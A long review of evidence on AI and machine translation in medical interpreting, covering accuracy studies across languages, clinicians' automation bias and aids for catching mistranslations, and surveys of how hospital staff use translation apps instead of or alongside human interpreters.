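*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 segments of speech from recorded outpatient visits, where doctors hesitate, change direction and leave sentences unfinished. The segments averaged 78.5 words. In early 2026, an investigator read them, including each "um" and "ah", into Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, which translated them into six languages. Interpreters translated the original recordings into the same languages.

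Other professionals then translated everything back into English without seeing the original. Two researchers looked for differences from what the doctor had said. A clinician then judged whether those differences mattered medically, without knowing the language or whether a person or the app had translated the segment. One instruction, "every morning even if you don't have a headache", came back as "if you don't have a headache every morning".

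| Language | Clinically wrong segments out of 14, Google Translate | Clinically wrong segments out of 14, interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The overall gap is too large to be due to chance, but the results for single languages are very uncertain. Two errors in 14 segments, for example, are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 43%. The interpreters' results also depend on very few people. Three of their four clinical errors were in Amharic, and Feinberg and colleagues warn that this may reflect one interpreter rather than the language.

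Parts of the method could have widened or narrowed the gap. One researcher checked the app's translations and another checked the interpreters', so if one was stricter, they could have passed more of that group's errors to the clinician. An investigator read aloud to the app, and was probably easier to understand than a doctor talking during an examination. The abstract and the results section also report different test statistics for the same comparisons, although the difference is significant in both.

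The interpreters had completed four-week courses, and none had national certification. More experienced interpreters might have made even fewer errors, as Flores and colleagues' results on training hours suggest.

### Why the results differ

The language made a large difference in the Seattle study and in the test of Google Translate's voice mode. Google Translate got 14% of segments clinically wrong in Spanish and Vietnamese, compared with 43% in the four less common languages. Developers have far less translated text to train models on in Somali or Burmese than in Spanish. Languages structured very differently from English are also harder to translate, which may be part of the problem in Chinese.

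It is harder to tell how much a script helps. LingualAI did well with scripted Spanish, while Google Translate made clinical errors in 2 of 14 segments of real Spanish speech. But the studies tested different systems, and the LingualAI study averaged ratings while the Google Translate study counted errors. Real speech should be harder to translate, because a doctor who restarts a sentence gives the software a fragment that it may translate as if it were complete. In Spanish, "por qué" (why) and "porque" (because) sound almost the same, so the software needs the speaker's intonation and the rest of the conversation to tell them apart.

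A system that uses more context may translate such speech better. For *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. In 2025, they gave GPT-4o and Google Translate written transcripts that kept the unfinished sentences. Medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 exchanges from 0 to 5, and the median rating was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate.

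That gap probably overstates the usual difference. The researchers told GPT-4o who was speaking and what kind of clinic it was, and they left out exchanges that all the systems had translated identically. They also used accurate transcripts, so the test didn't measure speech recognition, and they included no human translation for comparison. In the emergency department study, GPT-4o and Google Translate performed similarly on written discharge instructions. A large language model may have more of an advantage in conversation, where the meaning of a short reply depends on what came before.

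Giving the model context can also improve written translations. Researchers at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, got more fluent and readable discharge instructions when they told the model about the clinical situation and the intended reader, according to a 2026 report from the campus. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore get translations of different quality.

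All these results come from older models, so they can show only so much about a product that a hospital might buy today. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and AI has improved quickly since. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap in Chinese or even Somali. But better translation won't correct mishearings, so progress on written text may not carry over fully to speech in a noisy emergency room.

### What the companies report

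Some companies already say their AI is more accurate than a human interpreter. Opalite Health describes its translation as "proven to be superior to certified medical interpreters", at less than half the cost. Its launch announcement gives no error rates or test design, so a hospital can't judge the claim from it.

Heldenberg's *No Barrier AI Outperforms Traditional Medical Interpreters in First Study* describes a test that the company No Barrier first reported in October 2024. The test used 91 sentences from an imagined conversation between an English-speaking doctor and a Spanish-speaking patient. No Barrier's system made 64 errors, while phone interpreters from two agencies made 135 and 187. Two outside certified interpreters assessed the translations without knowing their source.

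Omissions were the largest source of the difference. The AI made 17, and the agencies' interpreters made 53 to 70. This is plausible, because a person has to remember a sentence before translating it and software doesn't. The agencies' interpreters were also much weaker when translating into Spanish than into English, while the AI performed almost equally well in both directions.

No Barrier chose the sentences and the agencies, and it had an obvious interest in the result. It advertises an accuracy score 25.3% above the agencies' average, but the scores it reports (6.38 for its AI, against 5.59 and 4.93 for the agencies) put it only about 21% above. Still, it is fair to question the human side of these comparisons, because certified interpreters recording a short script for a study may do better than phone interpreters in the middle of a shift. A hospital that wants to know what it would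 lose by switching should test the AI against the interpreters its doctors actually reach.

Boostlingo reports that its own system scored 72.7 on an automatic measure of Spanish-to-English translation, compared with 62.8 for SeamlessM4T, a model from Meta. A hospital can use such scores to choose between products, but they don't show whether either could replace an interpreter.

### The comparison with getting by

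Most of these studies compare AI with professional interpreters, and few compare it with getting by, which is often the real alternative. If a doctor would otherwise have relied on a patient's young daughter to interpret, an AI interpreter can make many more errors than a professional and still improve the visit.

The existing figures don't show whether a relative is safer than the app, because one is a share of errors and the other a share of everything translated. Flores and colleagues reported that 22% of ad hoc interpreters' errors could have had clinical consequences, while Feinberg and colleagues reported that 33.3% of all the segments the app translated were clinically wrong.

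AI could be bad enough to do harm even where it only fills gaps. Google Translate made clinical errors in seven times as many segments as the interpreters did, and the ratio for the Somali instructions was about the same. In the invented clinic, seven times the professional's error rate would be 35%, which is worse than the 30% error rate assumed for getting by. A doctor who knew this would not use the machine. But nobody has measured the real error rate for getting by in a way that allows the comparison.

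Error counts would also make getting by look better than it is. A doctor who points at a patient's belly and asks "Dolor?" makes no translation errors, but learns little and explains nothing. With an AI interpreter, the same doctor could ask when the pain started and what medicines the patient takes. The patient could be better off even if some of the translations were wrong.

A fairer test would measure what the patient understood. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a February 2026 paper in which Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford argue for this approach. For example, they would ask patients to identify safe behaviour after reading their discharge instructions. An AI system would pass if patients understood its translation about as well as a professional one, with stricter limits for life-threatening risks. Researchers could use the same questions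 to compare AI with a relative or no interpreter when no professional is available.

### Which calls matter most

For written Spanish instructions, replacing the professional translator with AI seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. It could also help families, since professional translations commonly take several days, by which time the patient has gone home, according to Martos and colleagues. The evidence for spoken Spanish is more limited. LingualAI's results make AI a reasonable choice for a routine exchange when no interpreter is free, but they come from scripts in one specialty and don't justify replacing the interpreter in a consent discussion.

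Results for written Chinese disagree so much that a hospital would have to test its own system on its own instructions. Results for Vietnamese are also uncertain. AI's error rate was three times that of professionals in written text, but in the small speech study AI made only two clinical errors and professionals made one.

The systems tested in Somali, Swahili, Burmese and Arabic made far too many errors to replace a professional. Using one instead of calling an interpreter could make the conversation much worse for a family that speaks one of these languages, even if the same change did little harm to Spanish-speaking families at the same hospital. An overall error rate would hide this difference, because Spanish speakers would make up most of the sample in most American hospitals. Staff may also be most tempted to use the machine for rarer languages, because an interpreter can take days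 to arrange.

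## Can clinicians tell when the machine needs a human?

Optional escalation works only if the user notices that something is wrong. In the invented clinic, a doctor who expected to notice four in five errors but noticed only one in five did more harm with a handoff than without it. In experiments, real clinicians caught many of a machine's mistakes when they could compare its advice with their own knowledge. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has much less to compare a translation with.

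### How automation bias works

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, a doctor using an AI interpreter might treat a symptom the patient never mentioned (commission), or fail to realise that a question about allergies never reached the patient (omission).

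Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system, and each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the system warned about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one instead. For the other three, it gave no warnings, and the students knew it would give none.

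| | No warnings | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student left out the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Good warnings helped students a great deal, but students with the faulty system did much worse than students without one. Lyell and colleagues had told them that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, likewise concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which also affects experts.

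A long run of good output makes people check less. Every check takes time, and most checks of a reliable machine find nothing, so skipping the next one seems reasonable. But people who stop checking also stop finding errors, and the machine's record then looks better than it is. For example, the machine in the invented clinic erred in 10% of encounters, but the doctor noticed an error in only 2%. At that rate, the doctor has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of noticing no errors in the first 30 encounters, although the machine will have erred in three of them on average.

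Workload can add to the problem because clinicians must divide their attention between checking and other tasks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable and they are doing several things at once at the end of a shift. These conditions occur together in many evening clinics.

However, the prescribing experiment doesn't support the claim about workload. When the warnings were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of simple cases, 79% of simple cases with an interruption, and 75% of complicated cases. The complicated cases may not have been demanding enough to test the claim, since students without warnings did about as well on them as on the simple ones.

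### When doctors can check the advice

Radiologists can look at the same image as the machine, but they still follow bad suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the same ten correct ratings first, so the study can't show how much those ratings contributed to the drop in accuracy.

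*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training and the freedom to ignore AI suggestions protect doctors from AI errors. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to look at suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

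Doctors whose AI suggestions contained planted errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Both groups used AI, so part of the gap may be because good advice helped rather than because bad advice hurt, and the trial doesn't show that flawed AI is worse than none. The course and the freedom to ignore the suggestions were not enough to close the gap.

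The most encouraging results come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, so they were not following the AI blindly.

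Physicians resisted the AI's wrong answers less often when its citations seemed to support them. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. But it makes sense that doctors would struggle most with wrong answers that look well supported.

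This may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label.

### Why a bad translation is harder to notice

The doctors in these experiments could examine the case themselves. The more experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better, presumably because they had more medical knowledge. But medical experience doesn't teach a doctor the patient's language. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and speech in a language the doctor doesn't know is very hard to verify.

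The person who hears a translation error often can't recognise it. If the machine turns a doctor's "changes in sensation" into "changes in poetry", the patient may be puzzled, but the doctor, who usually decides whether to call an interpreter, doesn't know that anything went wrong. When the patient speaks, the doctor can notice nonsense such as "liberty disease", but can't tell when a plausible sentence has lost the word "not".

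Clinicians can't rely on fluency to spot errors either, because an AI interpreter can deliver a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one. Fluent speech might also make people trust the machine more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this effect as plausible but found no studies that tested it directly.

The patient's reaction is also an unreliable guide. Patients may nod out of politeness or embarrassment, or because they think they have understood. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, cite evidence that people can overestimate how well they understand complicated discharge instructions. If a doctor asks "Do you understand?" through the machine, the patient will probably say yes whether or not they do.

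Asking the patient to repeat the plan in their own words is more useful. The same machine translates the answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove that all went well. But if the translated answer gives the wrong dose, either the patient has misunderstood or the machine has mistranslated the reply, and both are good reasons to call an interpreter.

Doctors can't check a professional interpreter's words either, but a professional is safer because they make fewer errors and can stop the conversation to ask what someone meant. With an AI interpreter, doctors have to rely more on outside help to find errors.

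### Two aids for doctors who can't read Chinese

Mehandru and colleagues tested two such aids, quality estimates and back-translation, with 65 doctors in the United States who knew no Chinese. A quality estimate is a computer's rating of a translation, made without a human translation to compare it with. In back-translation, the machine translates its output back into the original language so that the user can compare the result with the original text.

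The doctors read 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. The researchers had picked complex sentences and words with several meanings. Three bilingual doctors judged 13 of the translations inadequate and rated 9 as posing a moderate to life-threatening risk.

For each sentence, the participants decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first did this without help. The researchers then randomly assigned 30 of them to see quality estimates and 35 to see back-translations for the same sentences.

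The main score took confidence into account:

score = 100 × average of (+confidence ÷ 5 for a correct decision, −confidence ÷ 5 for a wrong one).

A doctor loses more points for being confidently wrong than for being wrong but unsure. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. In the results for individual sentences, however, back-translation was much better than quality estimates at exposing dangerous errors.

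| Instruction | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics at stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why you fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
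| Don't drink or drive while taking a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Nearly half of the doctors who saw quality estimates would have handed over the faulty antibiotic instructions. The estimates were partly responsible because they understated the risk of most of the dangerous translations. Of the nine riskiest, the software rated two as consistent with the original and five as keeping most of its meaning. Only two got the strongest warning.

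Doctors who used back-translation, by contrast, were worse at recognising good translations, probably because the second translation adds mistakes. In a hospital, back-translation would therefore lead to more unnecessary calls to interpreters, as well as more necessary ones. It can also hide a mistake if the machine happens to restore the right meaning when translating back.

The doctors who used back-translation also had less confidence in their system (1.6 out of 5) than those who used quality estimates (2.6), perhaps because they saw more of its mistakes. A hospital that asked its doctors which to use could easily end up with quality estimates, which missed more of the dangerous errors.

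Both the translation system and the quality estimates are several years old, so the exact rates may not apply to current products. The researchers also told the doctors to assume an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, which may have made the doctors more willing to share a doubtful translation.

### Sharing a Spanish translation

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested four aids on people without medical training. The analysis covered 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish, who imagined passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant read 20 English sentences with Spanish translations. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe to share and ten in need of review by a bilingual person. Participants made the same judgement about each translation, first without help and then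 with one of the four aids.

Without an aid, participants shared 73% of the safe translations and 49% of the unsafe ones. They could partly tell the two apart, perhaps because Spanish uses the same alphabet as English and shares many words with it. Those clues would be missing in Chinese and mostly missing in Somali.

| Aid | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Unsafe translations sent for review, after |
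|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59% | 65% | 55% |
| Written explanation by an AI | 63% | 69% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 62% |
| Table of questions and answers | 66% | 77% | 69% |

Software makes the question-and-answer table by writing questions about the original text and answering them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If one answer is "twice a day" and the other is "every two days", the user can see which part of the translation may be wrong. Users of this aid had the best final results, but they were already the most accurate without it. Back-translation improved accuracy by about the same amount, 11 percentage points.

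Highlighting helped least, and the improvement could have been due to chance. The highlights marked words in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read. One participant complained that only people who already knew Spanish could use them. The AI's written explanations helped participants catch many unsafe translations, but also led them to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, more often than with any other aid. Participants still rated the explanations as helpful as the question-and-answer table.

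Even with the best aid, participants would have shared 31% of the unsafe translations. They also had an easier choice than a doctor, because asking for a review had no drawback for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. A doctor who has to wait for an interpreter would probably let more doubtful translations pass.

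These aids suit written instructions better than conversation. A doctor can study a table of answers before printing a discharge sheet, but stopping to read one after every spoken sentence would use up the time the AI interpreter was meant to save.

### Does time pressure make it worse?

It is unclear whether doctors rely more on AI when they are in a hurry, because experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less.

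Their own experiment involved 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far each expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|).

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 25% would score 5 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.25. Ignoring the AI's estimate would score 0, and adopting it would score 1. The average reliance score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference.

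Relying more on the AI may have been reasonable. Without AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 percentage points with no time limit to 15.3 under the countdown. With AI, their average error under the countdown was 12.2 points, lower than when they worked alone with no time limit.

The countdown also didn't make the worst kind of mistake more common, where a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a judgement that had been on the right side of a clinically important threshold. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (7%) each with and without the countdown. Those estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

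There is some evidence that time pressure makes experts give AI more weight, but not that it makes them accept bad advice more often. Neither of the translation experiments varied the time available, so it is still an assumption that hurried doctors miss more mistranslations. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real clinic comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown on each one.

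Time pressure can prevent escalation even if it doesn't affect what doctors notice. A doctor may suspect that a translation is wrong and still decide that an interpreter would take too long. The evidence for this, from interviews with clinicians who got by without interpreters, is much better than the experimental evidence that time pressure weakens checking.

### Distrust, caution and better machines

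Some clinicians instead trust machines too little. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than a person's. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In the dermatology experiment, when physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 36% of the time.

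Distrust protects patients only if it leads the doctor to call an interpreter. A doctor who distrusts the machine may instead go back to pointing and nodding, which could be worse. Findings about distrust of AI advice may also apply poorly to translation, because a dermatologist who rejects an AI's diagnosis can use their own, while a doctor who rejects a translation has no other until an interpreter arrives.

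Limiting when the machine is used is more promising than relying on clinicians to spot mistranslations. Some health workers use translation apps only for greetings and simple questions, such as whether a patient is thirsty. They make this choice before the conversation starts, so it doesn't depend on noticing an error. This approach can fail if a simple question gets a serious answer, such as when a patient asked about thirst mentions chest pain. The nurse then has to realise that the conversation is no longer simple. If the machine translates the answer correctly, that is easier than detecting a wrong word in a language the nurse doesn't know.

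Better machines also leave fewer errors to notice. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, because the obvious nonsense is likely to disappear first. None of these experiments compared older and newer translation systems to find out. Even if it is true, the better machine can still be safer, since

missed errors = error rate × share of errors that the user fails to notice.

The doctor in the invented clinic missed an error in 8% of encounters, so a new machine with a 5% error rate would be an improvement even if the doctor noticed none of its errors.

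This holds only if doctors use the new machine for the same conversations as the old one, rather than trusting its good record and using it for consent to surgery too.

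## Is machine translation already replacing interpreters in health care?

Health workers sometimes use machine translation when they could have called an interpreter, but much of the use they describe fills gaps in interpreter coverage. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which show that staff use translation apps but not how many interpreter calls the apps have replaced.

### One in three British staff

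Nunes Vieira (2024) surveyed 2,520 people between February and April 2024 for *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* and found that 33% had used machine translation at work. About four in five respondents worked in health or social care, and the rest worked in legal services, the emergency services or the police. Among the 969 who gave their sector as medical or healthcare, the share who had used it works out at about 36%.

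Nunes Vieira recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. People who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with translation apps than their colleagues, which would raise the figure. But some respondents apparently forgot using machine translation, which would lower it. They said they had never used it at work and then described doing so, including one who had used Google Translate with an Italian woman who was losing her English to dementia.

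Many staff had used machine translation, but only 148 people, or 6% of the whole sample, used it at least once a week.

Much of this use was close to what interpreters do. Of the 829 users, 56% had used machine translation to speak with someone in the same place, and 78% had used it with the public or for public information. Nearly all (96%) had used Google Translate. Most (68%) said the decision to use machine translation was usually their own, while 15% said their employer recommended it and another 15% said the other person had started using it. Machine translation had never come up in workplace training for 72% of users.

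More than 80% of users agreed that machine translation worked well for their purposes. This is weak evidence that the translations were accurate, because users most often needed to translate from English into Polish, and few of them spoke Polish. A nurse who doesn't know Polish can only tell whether the conversation seemed to go well.

The 33% also can't be split into people who used an app instead of an interpreter and people who wouldn't have called an interpreter anyway, because it counts everyone who had used an app. A doctor who would otherwise have phoned an interpreter counts the same as a receptionist who would have used gestures.

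### While the interpreter is on the way

The survey also asked staff to describe what they had done. Their accounts are more useful than the percentages, and form the basis of Nunes Vieira's book *Translate* (2026).

Many of the accounts describe conversations for which nobody would have called an interpreter. A ward sister said patients used their phones to ask simple questions, such as when lunch was, and that the ward called a phone interpreter for anything more complex. A physiotherapy manager used machine translation to rebook appointments when interpreters didn't turn up, but considered it unsuitable for a complex assessment.

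Other staff used an app until the interpreter arrived. A supervisor in an emergency call centre used one to tell callers that the centre was trying to connect them to an interpreter, and a nurse used one for simple phrases. This fills the wait without reducing expert involvement, provided that the interpreter still joins. But if the first few minutes go well, staff may decide to stop waiting for the interpreter. The accounts don't show how often that happens.

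Some staff used machine translation when they had no interpreter. A cardiac physiologist used Google Translate to explain how to wear a 24-hour heart monitor when nobody had booked an interpreter. A theatre nurse used an app to position a woman on the operating table after the connection to a phone interpreter crashed. A dementia support worker knew that staff were not really meant to use Google Translate, but used it to calm very distressed patients whom staff would otherwise have had to hold and sedate. For such patients, an imperfect translation straight away may well be safer than a twenty-minute wait for a perfect one.

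A consultant paediatrician described parents who would finish a consultation through a phone interpreter, then come back with one more question and type it into Google Translate. The paediatrician thought staff should avoid machine translation wherever possible, but found it hard to justify spending five minutes getting an interpreter back for a yes-or-no answer. Such cases are harder to classify because the hospital's records would show a professional interpreter, although the parents had asked their last question without one.

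### From appointment times to symptoms

Simple exchanges can turn into clinical ones without anyone deciding they should. A care coordinator used machine translation both to confirm appointment times and to understand a patient's medical complaint. An assistant manager at a practice used it to register patients and to talk about their health needs. Receptionists and coordinators are often the first people a patient meets, so a patient may well describe a symptom to them before seeing anyone with clinical training.

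Other staff used machine translation for clinical work from the start. One pharmacist used it to take drug histories and advise patients on their medicines. A pharmacy technician used it after an operation to explain prescriptions and doses to a patient who spoke very little English. Twenty-one users mentioned consent, although the survey had no question about it. Losing an interpreter matters most in these conversations, but it is rarely clear from the short accounts whether the staff could have reached one.

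The clearest cases of substitution are those in which staff offered an interpreter and the patient declined. A sexual health adviser was explaining when to test for infections to a man whose English was good but not quite good enough. The man turned down a phone interpreter and asked for Google Translate. A midwife reported that women declined professional interpreters because they found it more convenient and private to use their partners or their phones.

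Cost also led some organisations to choose machine translation for written work. A managing director in healthcare used it to translate consent forms. This is harder to excuse than a nurse improvising at night, because a consent form can wait a few days for a translator and the organisation can then reuse the translation for years.

When Nunes Vieira asked the people who had never used machine translation at work whether they would consider it, few gave a firm no, and some said they would use it to ask patients about their medical history. Stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior, but the answers suggest that many of these people hadn't needed it yet.

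### Finland, and what hospitals know about their own staff

*Automatic translation in public services* (İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen, 2026) reports a later survey in Finland, which used a version of the same questionnaire and received 449 usable responses from public employees in autumn 2025. Of the respondents, 82% had used automatic translation to get past a language barrier at work, and about half of those users did so at least once a week.

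The Finnish researchers asked contacts and organisations to pass the invitation on, which probably attracted people interested in the subject, so their survey does not show that use had more than doubled since the British survey. Only 18 respondents worked in health or social services. Many of the others used the tools for email between languages they already partly knew, such as Finnish and Swedish, and only about a quarter of users had used them face to face. The survey is better evidence of a change in which tools people use. About half of the Finnish users had translated with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with 10% in Britain eighteen months earlier.

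Hospitals may not know whether their own staff use machine translation. *Translation Services and Technologies in the NHS* (2025), from the University of Surrey's Centre for Translation Studies, reports on freedom-of-information requests sent in 2023 to all 210 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services in England. Of the 187 that replied, 47 said they used machine translation in some way and 117 said they did not. But the researchers found it on the websites of 141 trusts, so at least 94 had it there without having reported using it.

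Only 28 trusts said they had a formal policy on machine translation, 9 had assessed its risks, and 8 offered training. Nearly all of them worked with professional translators or interpreters. A trust can easily have a contract with an interpreting company while its staff translate with their phones instead, and the trust would mention only the contract in its official reply.

Smaller organisations have the same problem. *Reaching multilingual communities* (Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez, 2026) surveyed 45 staff of charities, community groups and councils in the English West Midlands, most of them managers. Of the 41 who answered a question about machine translation, 24 said their organisation used it. In some cases, two people from the same organisation gave opposite answers.

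### General practice

University of Limerick researchers Cronin, Kelly and colleagues (2025) warn in *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice* that persistent use of Google Translate could replace scheduled interpreter bookings and leave clinicians too dependent on a tool not designed for medicine.

The warning is plausible, but the review contains no count of interpreter bookings to support it. Cronin and colleagues screened 220 articles from 2017 to 2024, and only five met their criteria. All five were interview or diary studies, and together they included 51 clinicians and other staff and 35 migrants. None took place in general practice, and two discussed chatbots that had not yet been built.

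The best figure for general practice comes from an Irish survey cited in the review, which found that 61% of participating GPs used Google Translate with patients who had limited English. Irish GPs don't routinely have access to interpreters, so much of this use may be for consultations where no interpreter was available. Cronin and colleagues also report that refugee and migrant organisations saw frequent use of Google Translate in GP consultations, even though patients strongly preferred an in-person interpreter.

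The reasons clinicians and patients gave for using machine translation are more informative than the totals. Some had no interpreter, while others worried about confidentiality, disliked phone interpreting, doubted an interpreter's quality or had too little time. Those without an interpreter used the app to fill a gap, but people with any of the other reasons might choose it even when an interpreter was available. Most of the American clinicians in one of the five studies used Google Translate when they already knew some of the patient's language and needed help with a word or phrase. Doctors at UCSF seldom used a professional interpreter in the same kinds of visits, even with a video cart at hand.

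When no interpreter was available, some clinicians thought a translation app was better than nothing, while others thought no translation was sometimes better than a wrong one. In their review, Cronin and colleagues side with the sceptics and recommend that health services stop using tools that have not been validated for medical interpreting. That would stop these apps from replacing interpreters, but it would also take them away from patients who have no other way to speak to their doctor. The recommendation makes more sense if services provide interpreters at the same time, as Cronin and colleagues also urge.

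### Families and doctors at an American children's hospital

Interviews from Pittsburgh give the strongest evidence that staff and families use AI mainly to fill gaps. *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews in the summer of 2024 with 22 clinicians and with 20 parents and other caregivers, who used 11 languages among them. Both groups generally relied on phone interpreters for spoken conversations about a child's care.

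Caregivers used Google Translate when they had no interpreter. They photographed medicine instructions to learn how many times a day to give a dose, and translated forms the front desk handed them. One Pashto-speaking caregiver took a daughter with severe toothache to a doctor, couldn't get an interpreter and used Google Translate for everything. A paediatrician who printed translated instructions hoped to have an interpreter check them first.

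But in the interviews, machine translation also sometimes replaced interpreters. An intensive care doctor described calls on which the interpreter was hard to hear, kept repeating questions or relayed answers that made no sense. The doctor had switched to Google Translate several times, and one family had asked to turn the interpreter off. The doctor and the families had an interpreter on the line but judged Google Translate to be better.

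This is the opposite of escalation, since the case passes from the expert to the machine. It would also be easy to miss, because even if the interpreter left after two minutes, the conversation would still count as involving an expert and the interpreting company's invoice would still show a call. To detect such switches, a hospital would have to compare the length of the call with the length of the conversation.

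Hospitals can also fix bad phone lines. If doctors stop using interpreters because they can't hear them, better equipment might lead doctors to use interpreters again for some of those conversations, whatever AI is available.

Some caregivers wanted AI for quick questions to nurses and for evenings and weekends, when they found interpreters harder to reach. People in both groups worried that AI would lead to a loss of human services. One clinician said a shift towards AI was already under way and feared there would be fewer interpreters.

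The caregivers had all used interpreting or translation services for a child's visit, so these interviews leave out families who never got an interpreter. Clinicians may also have been reluctant to admit to using an app instead of an approved service.

### What patients want

Some substitution happens because patients ask for it. A woman in labour who doesn't want a stranger listening, or a man who is embarrassed to discuss an infection, might understandably prefer a translation app. A Mandarin-speaking caregiver in Pittsburgh thought people might be more comfortable with no other person there, if the AI were good enough. The caregiver also said "AI is cold" and "human is warm", so one person can want the machine for one conversation and a human for another.

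Using an app may be less private than it seems, because a free app sends the conversation to a technology company. Patients also can't make an informed choice between an interpreter and an app without knowing how accurate the app is in their language. The risk may be very different for a Polish speaker than for a Somali speaker.

Overall, patients and families still seem to prefer human interpreters. The caregivers in Pittsburgh were open to AI, but wanted evidence that it was accurate and wanted hospitals to keep their interpreters. The Irish organisations that worked with Cronin and colleagues reported the same preference. So a hospital can't justify a general move to AI because some patients decline interpreters, but forcing an interpreter on those patients would be equally wrong.

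The table sorts the evidence by what staff or patients would probably have done without the machine.

| Source | What staff or patients did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nunes Vieira, survey totals | A third of British staff had used machine translation | Unclear |
| British staff accounts | Used an app for mealtimes, or until the interpreter joined | Gap-filling |
| British staff accounts | Used an app after a patient declined an interpreter | Substitution |
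| British staff accounts | Explained medicines or sought consent through an app | Unclear |
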